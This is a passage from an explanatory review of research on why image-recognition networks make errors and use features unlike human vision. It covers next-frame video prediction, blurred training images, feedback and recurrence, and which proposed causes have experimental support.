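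It is less clear why the models lacked those similarities at first. In the earlier study by Muttenthaler and colleagues, the number of parameters made no difference, which points to the training objective and data. But training with the teacher does not identify the cause, because the teacher adds new information about human categories, which can help whatever the original problem was. The teacher may also pass on its own errors, since most of the choices it supplies are predictions rather than human answers.

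### Video and child-like images

Children learn to see from a continuous stream in which objects turn, approach and disappear behind one another, whereas an ImageNet classifier learns from unrelated still photographs. If this difference causes misalignment, more photographs won't remove it, but a smaller amount of the right kind of video might.

Serre described a first test in his 2025 talk. His group used computer graphics to turn phone videos, in which people moved around everyday objects, into smooth sequences of rotations, movements and zooms. The collection covered only about 60 kinds of object. They gathered new human importance maps for these videos, then took a small ViT already trained on ImageNet, with a starting alignment of about 0.2, and trained it further in several ways.

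| Further training | Effect on classification | Effect on alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Name the object | Better | Little change |
| Fill in randomly hidden patches | Worse | Little change |
| Fill in regions hidden over several frames | Worse | Slightly better |
| Predict the next frame | Better on ImageNet | Clearly better |

Predicting the next frame also improved accuracy and alignment on ImageNet photographs, which suggests that the network hadn't just adapted to the videos. All four versions used the same video collection, so the comparison also shows that training on video isn't enough unless the task makes the network use what changes over time. Serre suggests that next-frame prediction favours features that remain stable as the viewpoint changes.

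He called these results very preliminary, since they come from one small network. They don't show whether the benefit would last with a larger network or more varied videos. His group also avoided recordings from head cameras worn by children because such recordings are hard to control, so the experiment tested learning from motion rather than from a child's actual visual experience.

Other researchers have imitated the blurriness of infants' early vision. Some networks trained on images that start out blurred have a fairly high shape bias, and Wolff and colleagues cite *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* as an example. But they also cite networks that Jang and Tong trained on blurred images. Those networks' error consistency with people was only slightly higher than normal and remained below 0.2.

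Blurring OpenCLIP's test images had a larger effect. Wolff and colleagues suggest that training on blurred images changes a network's errors by making it better at recognising such images. Blurring only the test images therefore works differently, and its success is not evidence that networks need to see blurred images early in training.

### Feedback and recurrence

In the visual cortex, later areas send signals back to earlier ones, and neurons within an area influence one another. Standard CNNs and transformers only pass information forward. Feedback could help people settle on one interpretation of an ambiguous picture or connect the visible parts of a partly hidden object.

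In Ollikka and colleagues' experiment with unusual poses, people did about as badly as the networks after a 40-millisecond glimpse but got almost everything right with unlimited time. This shows that extra processing helps, but it doesn't show which kind. People may have used feedback, but they could also look at different parts of the picture and reason about what they saw.

Some tests used brief viewing and a noise mask to limit feedback, so feedback can't easily explain the misalignment in those tests. A lack of recurrence within an area doesn't seem to explain it either. CORnet-S has this recurrence, but no feedback from later areas to earlier ones, and it had no special advantage in error consistency or shape bias. In Gokce and Schrimpf's controlled study, its early advantage in neural alignment disappeared as the training set grew, as did most other differences between architectures.

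Serre doubts that architecture is the main problem for object recognition. His group managed to harmonize every architecture it tried, including CNNs and transformers, and he takes this as a sign that the limitation lies in the training. This is a reasonable argument against the claim that such networks cannot learn human-like features, but a weaker one about what they learn without human maps. A transformer may be able to imitate people when trained to do so, yet still be more likely than a brain-like network to learn something else without that training.

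The stars and moons task shows how this can happen. Geirhos and colleagues note that a CNN could not have used position in that task, because it applies the same filters everywhere. With the same pictures and labels, one architecture can use a shortcut that another cannot. Real photographs contain many more cues, so a network that cannot use one may use another.

Depth is one possible link between scale and human-unlike errors. Serre points out that AlexNet has about as many stages as there are areas in the human visual pathway for recognition, while recent networks have the equivalent of hundreds. Linsley and colleagues considered whether this extra depth makes networks less like the brain. Their harmonized networks improved without becoming shallower, which is evidence against this. Extra layers can also serve some of the functions of feedback, since a network that repeats a computation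 several times is equivalent to a deeper one that uses the same weights at each step.

Serre still expects brain-like feedback to be important, particularly for visual reasoning that goes beyond naming an object, and that may be right. But the idea that missing feedback causes the errors and feature maps in ordinary recognition tests remains a conjecture.

### Which causes have experimental support

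The training objective is the best-supported cause. Without changing the architecture, researchers have made networks' feature maps more human-like by directly rewarding the match with humans and, apparently, by training a network to predict video frames. The evidence that fine detail causes networks and people to make different errors is also strong, but mainly for pictures that people see only briefly.

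Experiments have also shown that networks can learn shortcuts and patterns that people hardly notice. It is uncertain how much of the misalignment on normal photographs comes from these shortcuts and patterns, partly because a network can usually use many cues at once. The evidence for the role of child-like data is preliminary, and the evidence for the role of feedback comes mostly from what people can do with more time.

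None of these experiments shows why alignment might change with scale. To find out, researchers would have to apply one of the changes to networks that differ only in size or in the amount of training data. If the change removed the cause of a decline in alignment, alignment should improve most in the largest networks. An equal improvement at all sizes would leave the decline unexplained.
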